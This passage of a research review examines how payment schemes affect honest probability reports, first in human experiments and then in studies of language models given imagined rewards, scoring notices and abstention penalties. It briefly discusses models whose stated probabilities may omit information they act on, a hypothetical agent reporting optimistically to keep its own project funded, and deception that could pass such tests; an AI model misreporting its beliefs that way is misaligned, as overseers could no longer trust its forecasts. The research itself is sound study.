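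Risk aversion cannot be the whole explanation. Some events had the same probabilities as the others but were harder to work out because they depended on the sum of the two dice. In the control group, a ten-point increase in the true probability raised the typical report by 7.4 points for the easier events but by only 4.9 points for the harder ones. If participants had weighed known probabilities correctly, risk aversion would have affected their reports for both kinds of event equally. Armantier and Treich suggest that participants were averse to ambiguity as well as to risk, but some may have been unsure of the answer and stayed near the middle of the scale.

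### Correcting the payment for a known degree of caution

If the payer knows $\theta$, she can make honesty the best policy again by changing the formula. Liu and Saona characterize all the rules that achieve this under exponential utility. With payments between zero and one dollar, one of them is

$$s(r,y) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\left[e^{-\theta} + (1-e^{-\theta})(r-y)^2\right].$$

This rule makes the forecaster's utility, rather than the money paid, follow the Brier score. At $\theta = 2$, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would report about 60% under the ordinary Brier payment and 70% under the corrected one.

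The payer rarely knows how risk-averse the forecaster is. Liu and Saona prove that a rule that keeps honesty optimal for every degree of risk aversion must either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome rated more likely occurs and a smaller one if it doesn't. The only exception is that reports of exactly 0% or 100% allow some extra penalties. Apart from those extremes, the payer learns at most which side of 50% the forecaster is on. Getting a finer report requires an assumption about the forecaster's attitude to risk.

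The paper also shows that paying for research can conflict with paying for precise reports. With capped payments and a known $\theta$, a rule that best motivates research can be very coarse, with one set of payments for every report above the starting estimate and another for every report below it. If the starting estimate is 50%, the forecaster has good reason to find out which outcome is more likely but no reason to report 75% rather than 90%. Caution can also raise the value of research slightly before lowering it. In Liu and Saona's example, research will move the forecaster from 50% to either 25% or 75%, and a correct call pays one dollar. The research is worth 25 cents to someone indifferent to risk and 26 cents to someone mildly cautious, but its value falls toward zero as caution increases further.

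### Bonuses, side bets and preferred outcomes

The bonus groups in Ouagadougou show how a forecaster's other interests can affect a report. Someone who will receive 8,000 francs if an event happens is already well off in that case, so a cautious person reports a lower probability, which pays more if the event doesn't happen. Armantier and Treich's theory implied that people with the 8,000-franc bonus would underreport every event, and that those with the 2,000-franc bonus would report honestly only when the probability was 25%. As the theory predicted, reports for likely events fell, and fell further with the larger bonus. But the effect was smaller than predicted, and the two groups' reports matched the true probability at about 39% and 43%.

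In the side-bet groups, participants received 2,000 francs and could stake any part of it on the event. In theory, hedging with such a bet can make the report independent of the person's belief. A small change in the report moves money from one outcome to the other at a rate that depends on the report, while the bet moves money at a fixed rate. A cautious person who can do both adjusts the report until the two rates match. If a winning bet doubles the stake, they match at a report of 50%, and if it quadruples the stake, they match at 25%. Within a certain range of beliefs, the report stays at that value and only the size of the bet reflects the belief.

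The students did not go nearly that far. They bet something even on unlikely events and did not bet everything on likely ones. But they tended to bet heavily on likely events and report lower probabilities for them than the control group did, in effect using the report to insure the bet.

Forecasters may also care about the outcome for reasons the experimenter did not create. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, imagines a woman who privately gives her paralyzed husband a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together, so she would bet on his recovery as if the chance were higher. An observer who saw only her bets could not separate her belief from her feelings. The same problem arises with the Democrats who bought contracts on Hillary Clinton.

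In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) partly remedies such cases by adding one question. After a Democrat has reported a probability that her party will win, the researcher offers her a choice of two coin tosses. In the first, she either wins a prize and the party receives a donation, or neither happens. In the second, exactly one of the two happens. If she prefers the first toss, money is worth more to her when her party wins, and her report was too high. If she prefers the second, her report was too low. Her choice shows the direction of the misreport but not its size.

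### Paying in chances to win a prize

Economists looked for a payment that would keep cautious people honest without anyone having to measure their caution. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed paying forecasters with a chance to win a fixed prize. The forecaster wins if the squared error of the report is smaller than a random number drawn between zero and one.

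A forecaster with a squared error of 0.09 therefore wins 91% of the time. Each cent of the Brier payment becomes a percentage point of her chance of winning, so shading a belief of 70% to 60% lowers that chance by one point. Her attitude to risk no longer matters, because she gets either the prize or nothing, and anyone who wants the prize should want the highest chance of winning it. The rule assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whatever happens, so it would not help in Tsakas's examples.

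Early tests found the new rule more accurate than the ordinary Brier payment, and it soon became popular. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, list about thirty studies that used it. They also tested whether knowing the incentives makes people more honest. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw on a screen the probability that a computer had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, for example eight chances in ten, and then had to state the chance that the urn was red. Students in every group could win eight dollars and were told that an honest answer gave the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed only in what else they learned about the payment.

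| What participants learned about the payment | Misreports, all cases | Misreports when the chance was not 50% | Shifted toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A short verbal description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that honesty gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

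Full information about the incentives nearly doubled the rate of misreports, which were off by 17 points on average. Half of the students who saw no numbers about the incentives reported honestly in all ten rounds, but only 15% of those who saw all the numbers did.

The displayed chances of winning may have tempted students to misreport. With a true chance of 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This looks like giving up five percentage points to gain fifteen, but the gain applies only in the less likely case, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. Several students wrote that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning with either urn. The calculator that averaged the chances for students removed the pull toward 50%, but many misreports remained. Danz and colleagues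 attribute about a quarter of the misreports in the full-information group to trouble combining the chances, 38% to the task itself, and the rest to some other feature of the incentives.

Another group learned about the payment gradually, from feedback after each round. Their misreporting rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. By the end, 27.5% of their reports on uneven chances had moved toward the nearer extreme and only 8.7% toward 50%. Danz and colleagues count the increase as further evidence of a bias toward the center, but these figures do not support that direction. The students may have erred toward the extremes because feedback covered only the urn that had come up, and for that urn a more extreme report usually looks better in hindsight.

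Danz and colleagues also found the effect with private beliefs, where nobody can check the answer. They repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which people add numbers under time pressure and then estimate their chance of ranking first among four. When participants got no numerical information about the payment, men rated their chances 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they got that information, the gap was four points and no longer significant, mostly because the men's estimates moved toward the middle. A researcher using the fully explained rule would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

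Students' caution in separate gambling choices did not predict misreporting, either in these experiments or in a version that paid cash by the Brier formula. This raises a doubt about risk aversion as an explanation for the Ouagadougou results, where confusion over the payment table could also have pushed choices toward the center. But the imaginary-pay group there used the same table and reported almost honestly. Confusion probably explains some of the shading toward the center at ordinary stakes, while the further shading for a month's salary looks like real caution.

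All the students in Pittsburgh were playing for the same eight dollars, so the experiment tested what people knew about the payment, not its size. None of this shows that people report better without a reward. Danz and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. But in the more recent *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several such payment rules with simply asking people online, and found that the rules did not always produce better data.

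### Larger prizes for correct reasoning

A large payment might still be worthwhile if it led people to think harder and form better beliefs. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first did one kind of reasoning task for no reward, then another kind for up to 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings. The larger sum, about 130 dollars, was more than the students' median monthly income.

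One task asked students how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive. Of women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive, so the correct answer is roughly 7.8%. Most people answer far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is. Students earned the money if they came within two percentage points of the correct answer.

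With the large prize, students spent about 40% longer on the tasks, but their answers barely improved. Error rates remained between 40% and 90%, depending on the task. Only one of the six tasks, a set of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, showed a significant gain between the small and the large prize. Response times were nearly identical with no prize and with the small one, though this comparison is weaker because everyone did the unpaid task first. A panel of 68 specialist researchers had predicted a 25% improvement from introducing the small prize and another 25% from the large one.

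Enke and colleagues suggest that the students were motivated enough but lacked a method. Someone who doesn't know how to combine the two error rates with the rarity of the disease gains little from trying longer. These tasks paid for correct answers rather than honest forecasts, so they provide evidence about how a stake affects belief. Together with the dice experiment, the results suggest that very high pay can distort a report without much improving the belief behind it.

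### Possible counterparts in a language model

People are risk-averse about money because it affects their lives, but a language model has no living expenses. Training that compares each answer's reward with the group average also favors a higher expected reward over a safer one. Something like caution could still arise if a model runs an account with a limited balance, because it then has a practical reason to avoid large losses. A model trained on human writing may also imitate a cautious person when a prompt describes a large payment.

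The distortions that bonuses and side bets produced in Ouagadougou also depend on the forecaster's caution. If a forecaster cares only about its total expected payoff, a bonus or side bet adds the same expected amount whatever it reports, so an honest report is still best. This holds even for an AI agent that forecasts an event while holding a position in the same market, unless its report can influence the event or the market price. For example, an agent that forecasts whether its own project will finish on time might gain from an optimistic report that keeps the project funded.

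Fatigue is a human problem, and it does not explain the misreports in Pittsburgh, because the misreport rate in the full-information group stayed flat over ten rounds. Difficulty combining two chances of winning should matter little for a model that can do the arithmetic. The attraction of a guaranteed 75% chance of winning is harder to rule out, since a model could have learned to hedge from human writing. Researchers could test for this with the Pittsburgh design by giving a model the probability, varying how much detail about the payment the prompt includes, and checking whether the model reports the probability it was given.

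## Telling a language model that its forecast will be rewarded

The easiest way to give a language model a stake in its forecast is to describe one in the prompt. The model's weights stay the same and nobody pays anything, so any change in the forecast comes from the prompt's wording. Researchers have promised models invented coins, cash bonuses and extra computing power, and have told models how their forecasts would be graded. These promises have barely changed how well recent models answer questions, but they have changed which tasks and gambles some models choose.

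### Betting with invented coins

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predict whether six other models would answer each of 100 mathematics questions correctly. The forecasters saw each question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. In the control runs, they only predicted success or failure. In the betting runs, they also started with a million units of an imaginary currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction. They won the stake if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. Their total stakes in each round of 25 questions could not exceed their current balance. Each forecaster completed three runs of 600 predictions in each condition, for a total of 5,400 predictions per condition.

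The betting runs were right 81.5% of the time and the control runs 79.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.089$). However, the betting runs improved much faster.

| Round | Control | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |

Accuracy rose by 12.0 points between the first and last rounds with betting and by 2.9 points without it ($p = 0.011$). Nearly half of that difference arose because the betting runs started with lower accuracy.

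The forecasters may also have improved mostly by finding a simple rule. Four of the answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, while Gemma 2 2B got 22% and Claude 3 Haiku 38%. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time, which beats the average in both conditions. Forecasters predicted success for the weak models 48% of the time in the control runs and 31% in the betting runs. Two Mistral runs and one Qwen run with betting had identical accuracy in each of the last three rounds, which suggests that they had settled on the same rule. Todasco speculates that a falling balance is a more noticeable signal to a model than a list of wrong answers.

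We can't attribute any of this to the stake itself, because the two conditions differed in several other ways. The control prompt described the model as a careful forecaster who should predict as many answers as possible, while the betting prompt described it as an expert gambler who hoped to earn coins. Having to choose a stake may also lead a model to assess its confidence, whether or not the coins themselves have any effect. After each round, the betting runs received an updated balance as well as the results. Every betting run also began with the same million coins, so the experiment never compared a small stake with a large one. A cleaner test would keep the role, output and feedback the same and change only the number of coins. Todasco also acknowledges that he did very little to convince the models that LLMCoin mattered.

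### What a bet at even odds reveals

The larger the bet, the more often the prediction was right.

| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco considers this the main result, since a yes or no answer is the same whether the forecaster is 55% or 95% sure. But the control runs never asked for a percentage, and asking for one might have revealed just as much without any coins.

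Growing balances explain part of the pattern. In the first round, a forecaster could stake 6,667 coins per prediction on average, and by the fourth the average balance allowed more than 28,000. Accuracy also rose over those rounds, so large bets would have been right more often even if the forecasters had divided their coins evenly within each round. That could account for at most about 12 points of the 25-point accuracy gap between the smallest and largest bets, so the models evidently did bet more when they had better reason to be confident.

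Even so, the size of a bet at even odds does not translate into a probability. If a forecaster believes that a prediction has a chance $q$ of being right and stakes $s$ coins on it, the expected gain is

$$qs - (1-q)s = (2q-1)s.$$

Whenever $q$ is above one half, this gain rises linearly with the stake. A forecaster who cares only about the expected number of coins should therefore bet the maximum whether its belief is 51% or 99%, and an observer could not tell the two beliefs apart.

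With a balance limited to a million coins and 150 compulsory bets, the best plan for a single round is to stake the maximum of 100,000 on each of the nine surest predictions, 99,860 on the tenth and one coin on each of the other 140. The bets then show which ten predictions the forecaster trusts most, but still not how much. Planning for later rounds may justify spreading the coins a little more, because each extra coin is worth less once the surest bets have reached the maximum.

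The models did not bet this way. Given their average balances, the plan would have produced about 850 maximum bets across the nine runs, but they placed only 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more. Qwen began one run by betting one coin on each of the 150 predictions.

Todasco compares Qwen's later bets to the Kelly rule, a strategy for gamblers who want their money to grow steadily. For a single bet at even odds, the rule is to stake a fraction $2q-1$ of the balance, where $q$ is the believed probability of winning, so 10% at a belief of 55% and 90% at a belief of 95%. We could calculate a forecaster's belief from a single bet if it followed this rule exactly, but the formula fails here because 150 bets had to share one balance. It would convert a stake of 40,000 from a million coins to a belief of 52%, yet bets of at least that size were right 99% of the time. To read probabilities from the stakes,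 we would need to know how each model divided its coins, and we can't learn that from the experiment.

Varying the odds avoids much of this problem. Smolin and Wilder, for instance, offered hypothetical bets that break even at beliefs of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that accepts the 10% bet but declines the 20% bet behaves as if its belief is between 10% and 20%, provided it treats the points as worth having.

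### Announcing a grade by squared error

A prompt can also describe a proper scoring rule and ask for the probability directly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026) tried this with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The models estimated the chance that a patient had heart disease, diabetes, a fever or, for a crying infant, colic. Each task had 200 cases, and each model answered every case five times. One version of the prompt only asked for the probability. Another began with a notice, marked as important, that the researchers would evaluate the estimate by its squared difference from the true outcome.

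To judge whether the notice mattered, we need to know how much answers to the same prompt vary. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$, two independent answers will typically differ by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ (the root-mean-square difference). The table's last column applies this formula to the standard deviations that Yamin and colleagues reported. All figures are averages over the four tasks, in percentage points.

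| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers | Difference with the notice | Difference expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 13.6 |

Telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 that their forecasts would be rewarded changed their answers no more than asking again would have. GPT-5's answers with and without the notice differed by less than one standard deviation, the minimum expected on this measure if the answers were independent. Either the paired answers shared some of their randomness, or the researchers calculated the two columns in slightly different ways.

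The notice did change Llama-4 Scout's answers, by about 17 points once the variation expected by chance is removed. The effect was largest for diabetes, where repeated answers varied by only 4 points but the notice changed them by 25. Because the measure squares every difference, it does not show whether the new answers were higher or lower, or closer to the truth.

The lack of an effect on the stronger models is hard to interpret. They may have ignored the notice, or they may already have been reporting their beliefs, in which case they had no reason to change their answers because squared error rewards honesty. The notice also named no amount, so the result doesn't show whether a larger reward would have more effect.

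A rule that rewards a dishonest answer would be more revealing. Yamin and colleagues also wrote a prompt announcing that they would grade by absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome. This rewards exaggeration, as does a score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome. A model with a belief of 70% would answer 100% if it were trying to get the best grade, and 70% if it ignored the grade. If a model's answers moved by the same amount under both notices, it would probably be reacting to the extra text. However, both notices also include a request for the model's "best probability estimate", which a model could take as an instruction to be honest whatever the grade.

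Yamin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the models' ordinary reports omit information. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to either diagnose the same patient or decline. Suppose a model gives two patients a 60% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only the one who really has it. The diagnosis then contains information that the report lacks. The models' decisions added some information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision to a statistical predictor that already used the reported probability reduced the predictor's squared error by 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. For DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average reduction was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

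Information can be missing from a model's report without the model having withheld it. The reports varied by about ten points from one conversation to the next, so a decision from a fresh conversation is partly a second noisy reading of the same belief, and two such readings are more informative than one. Yamin and colleagues also warn that a model capable of sophisticated deception could pass their tests.

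### Money, threats and encouragement

More researchers have tested whether promises and threats improve models' performance than have tested whether they change the probabilities models report. The performance results still matter for forecasting, because a model that tries harder could form a more accurate belief.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short statements before 1,305 tasks, such as writing code and counting to a billion. One statement promised $1,000 for success. Others threatened punishment, offered encouragement, or said that trying hard was pointless. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all much weaker than current models.

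The statements clearly affected which tasks the models chose. When the researchers offered two tasks and attached the 1,000-dollar reward to one, the models picked that one 81% of the time on average. They picked a task 62% of the time when it carried a threat of punishment, and only 12.5% of the time when the prompt called the effort futile. GPT-4o was an exception, choosing the threatened task 43% of the time.

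Promises did much less to improve the quality of the work, which GPT-4o graded. Rewards and encouragement helped only some models in some cases, and threatening a loss of money generally worked better than promising a gain. Discouraging statements lowered quality in all the models. The models may have been obeying, since telling a model that "there is no point in trying hard" is close to telling it to do less.

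*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a better control. The study gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small Sudoku puzzles. One prompt promised 50 cents for each correct answer. A matching prompt said there was no payment or bonus, and a third did not mention money.

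The models got 68.6% of answers right with the promise, 68.1% when the prompt ruled out payment, and 68.5% when it didn't mention money. Asking the models to act as human participants made no difference either. With 3,680 answers per condition, a simple estimate of sampling error gives an average effect of the promise, compared with ruling out payment, of between a 1.6-point loss and a 2.6-point gain. The test would have detected a large gain but could have missed one as small as that in Todasco's experiment.

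Language models that reason before answering can vary their effort by writing more or less before they stop. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a language model has no effort to adjust because every query triggers a fixed computation. The experiment left models little room to vary their effort, though, because it limited each response to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and counted anything longer as wrong. A promised reward might have more effect if a forecaster could decide how many searches to run or how long to think.

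The two studies are consistent if mentioning a reward mostly affects decisions that the task leaves open. A sum has one correct answer, and a model that can find it will usually do so with or without a bonus. When a model chooses between two unrelated tasks, nothing else in the prompt determines the choice, so a mention of 1,000 dollars can change it. A probability report probably falls between these cases, because the evidence narrows the range of sensible answers but doesn't determine a single number.

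### Control sentences

A statement about money can also change a forecast simply because it adds text to the prompt. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar asked models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, then checked whether the answers were consistent. In one bad case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who could trade contracts at those prices, each paying one dollar if its outcome occurred, could buy the two narrow contracts, sell the broad one and make 3.3 cents whatever the stock did. This guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

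The researchers then tested gpt-oss-120b again, adding one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast. A note that this person had about 10% of their savings in the company made the forecasts significantly less consistent. So did a note that the person had drunk coffee that morning, and another that their phone battery was at 70%. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so chance variation was not the main cause of its inconsistency.

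The irrelevant note about coffee can also disturb the model's forecasts, so we can't attribute the savings note's effect to the risk to someone's savings unless that effect is larger than the coffee note's or different from it. The experiment measured consistency, so we don't know whether any of the notes pushed the forecasts up or down.

A prompt that mentions a stake needs a control prompt with an equally long statement unrelated to the forecast. Nahum and colleagues compared their promises, and Yamin and colleagues their notice about squared error, only with prompts that had no added statement. Llama-4 Scout's 17-point reaction may therefore be a response to any paragraph marked as important. Replacing the notice with one of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as how the clinic stores its records, would help to show whether it is.

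Another control is to tell the model that it will not be rewarded. Belotti and colleagues did this, as did *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), which tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with offers of tips from $1 to $1,000 and with a statement that the user would not tip. But a refusal to pay is not neutral, since it could discourage a model that imitates people. Belotti and colleagues guarded against this with a third prompt that did not mention money. To test the effect of a stake's size, the best control is the same sentence with a different amount.

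### Imaginary amounts and consequences described as real

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, varied the amount in this way, but for gambles rather than forecasts. The models chose between a sure sum and an even chance of a lower or higher one. The researchers raised the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million and measured what share of that value each model would give up for certainty. The share rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It stayed close to zero for Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick.

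If a model applied this caution to its forecasts, a larger imaginary payment would make them less honest, as a month's salary did for the students in Ouagadougou. For example, a forecaster might have power utility, a standard formula for caution about money, and no wealth apart from a Brier payment. If it believes 70% and would give up 5% of the gamble's value for certainty, its best report is about 66%. If it would give up 15%, the best report falls to about 62%. However, a model might not apply its caution about gambles to probability reports, and neither GPT-5 nor DeepSeek R1 clearly shifted its reports under squared error.

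Imaginary amounts can affect models in stranger ways than making them cautious. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by a constant changed how often models cooperated, by as much as 64 percentage points for Grok. The five models responded in different and often opposite ways, and much of the change came from shrinking the payoffs to amounts that no person would consider meaningfully different. A model that reacts to a larger number in the prompt may therefore not be reacting to the higher stake.

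The amounts in these experiments were all hypothetical. An ideal test of whether a model cares about receiving a reward would use the same payoff table in two conditions, telling the model that the payment is real in one and imaginary in the other. Mikaelson and colleagues came fairly close. They first had nine models gamble for tokens with no stated value, then told them what the tokens would determine. For the model itself or another AI, more tokens would mean more GPU cores (the processors that AI systems run on) or stronger steering toward helpful behavior. For a person, each token was worth ten dollars.

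Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change in preference, 18 of them toward the sure amount. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of the consequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to GPU cores or steering, but when the tokens represented a person's money, the sure amount it would accept in place of a gamble worth ten tokens on average fell by 0.67 tokens.

The same paper also tested how three of these nine models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, react to irrelevant changes in the prompt. Adding sentences such as one stating that a financial adviser would review the answer moved Claude Opus 5's choices by up to 0.9 tokens, even after the researchers excluded the most extreme fifth of the variants. Its reactions to GPU cores and steering could therefore partly reflect sensitivity to irrelevant wording. Gemini's choices hardly moved in that test, so its response to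 a person's money is more likely to be a response to the money itself.

Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to convince the models that anyone would deliver the rewards, and they take no position on whether the models believed it. A researcher could make a genuine offer, for example by promising a donation for accurate forecasts and then paying it, but the prompt would be the same whether or not the researcher intended to pay. Fine-tuning of the kind that Højmark and colleagues used might avoid this problem, though it also changes the model's weights.

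## Whether a model's choices follow its stated probabilities when payoffs change

Suppose a forecaster gives frost tonight a 30% chance, and two farmers can each cover their crops for 100 dollars. Frost on bare crops would cost the first farmer 1,000 dollars and the second 200. Their expected losses without covers are 300 and 60 dollars, so only the first should cover his crops. Both farmers need the same forecast. If the forecaster raised it to 60% because the first farmer had so much to lose, the second would cover his crops too, spending 100 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 60.

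When payoffs change, a language model that both forecasts and acts should change its decisions but not its stated probability. The LLMCoin bets all paid even odds, so they could not test whether models do this. Other researchers have varied the penalty for a mistake and recorded the models' decisions and stated confidence.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Many of these tests use quiz questions that the model may decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A model that believes its answer has a probability $c$ of being right expects to earn

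$$c - (1-c)\lambda$$

by giving it. This is positive only if $c$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To set the threshold at a chosen level $t$, the examiner makes an error cost $t/(1-t)$ points. At $t = 0.9$ an error costs nine points, and a model that is exactly 90% sure breaks even, because it gains 0.9 points on average from being right and loses 0.9 from being wrong.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected points from answering when 80% sure |
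|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 |
| 100 | 99% | −19.20 |

The confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change it, so these experiments test whether a model responds to that ratio and not to the overall size of the payoffs. A risk-averse model should have a higher threshold than the table shows, because declining is the safe choice.

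Ordinary quizzes have a threshold of zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that grading by accuracy alone rewards guessing, since a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. They propose stating a threshold $t$ in the prompt, with one point for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and $t$ points for declining. Subtracting $t$ from every payoff and dividing by $1-t$ gives the version above, so the two rules are equivalent.

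### Answering at any price

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a test called RiskEval. They told each model that it was a careful expert test-taker, explained the scoring, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence. The penalty for an error ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. They did not give the threshold, so the models had to work it out. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and two easier sets, GPQA Diamond (graduate science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

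Raising the penalty hardly changed how often the models declined to answer. They still answered most questions even when an error lost 100 times as many points as a correct answer earned. The next table covers Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, where a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. Wang and colleagues divided each score by $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty, to make scores comparable across penalties. A model that declined every question would score zero.

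| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
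| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.84 | −0.19 |

GPT-5 nano is the clearest case of a model acting against its stated confidence. If it had followed that confidence, it would have declined nearly everything and avoided almost all of its loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have had about 60% of its loss even if it had followed its stated confidence, because it was often very confident and wrong.

The models' stated confidence also stayed flat as the penalty rose, which Wang and colleagues call desirable. A good forecaster's confidence would stay flat, but so would that of a model that ignored the scoring, and the models' choices suggest they were closer to ignoring it. Risk aversion can't explain those choices, since a cautious model would have declined more often than the rule requires.

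The prompt may be partly responsible, since it included the instruction to "provide your best answer" and mentioned declining only in one line of the scoring. A second version added instructions to use confidence to decide and to abstain if not confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer. The models also lost far fewer points by not following their stated confidence on questions they could usually answer. On GPQA Diamond, following its stated confidence would have raised Gemini 3 Flash's score, averaged over all penalties, only from 0.37 to 0.39.

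### Telling a model how to decline

If the models had overlooked the option to decline, offering it more clearly should help. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the effect of a clearer offer separately from the effect of the threshold. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints of small open models, covering three training stages each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. They answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with and without an added line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain".

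At a threshold of 75%, adding the line raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed that share by less than one percentage point.

| Questions declined | No added line, 50% threshold | No added line, 90% threshold | Added line, 50% threshold | Added line, 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
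| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

A model that already declines 93% of questions can't decline many more, but Phi-4 could have, and its rate changed by only three points. Without the added line, the 12 checkpoints declined fewer questions at the higher threshold, although the rule requires them to decline more. Some also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed belief can justify. This happened on 13.5% of questions for the average checkpoint and 40% for the worst.

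The jump from 20% to 91% happened because the models were responding to the wording of the prompt, not because they had become careful about errors. A line asking for a brief reply lowered the share of declined questions to 9%, and a line that permitted declining but set no threshold raised it to 55%.

The models may have lacked a usable estimate of their own accuracy, so Moon supplied one. Each model was shown one of its own answers and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. When the prompt posed the same choice without a question or answer, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Seeing an actual answer seems to have interfered with comparing the probability to the threshold, which these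 models could partly do. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, which makes their results harder to interpret.

Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31 with the answer in view, but these are the models that barely changed how often they declined. Evidently, a model that can compare a given probability with a threshold does not necessarily do the same with its own.

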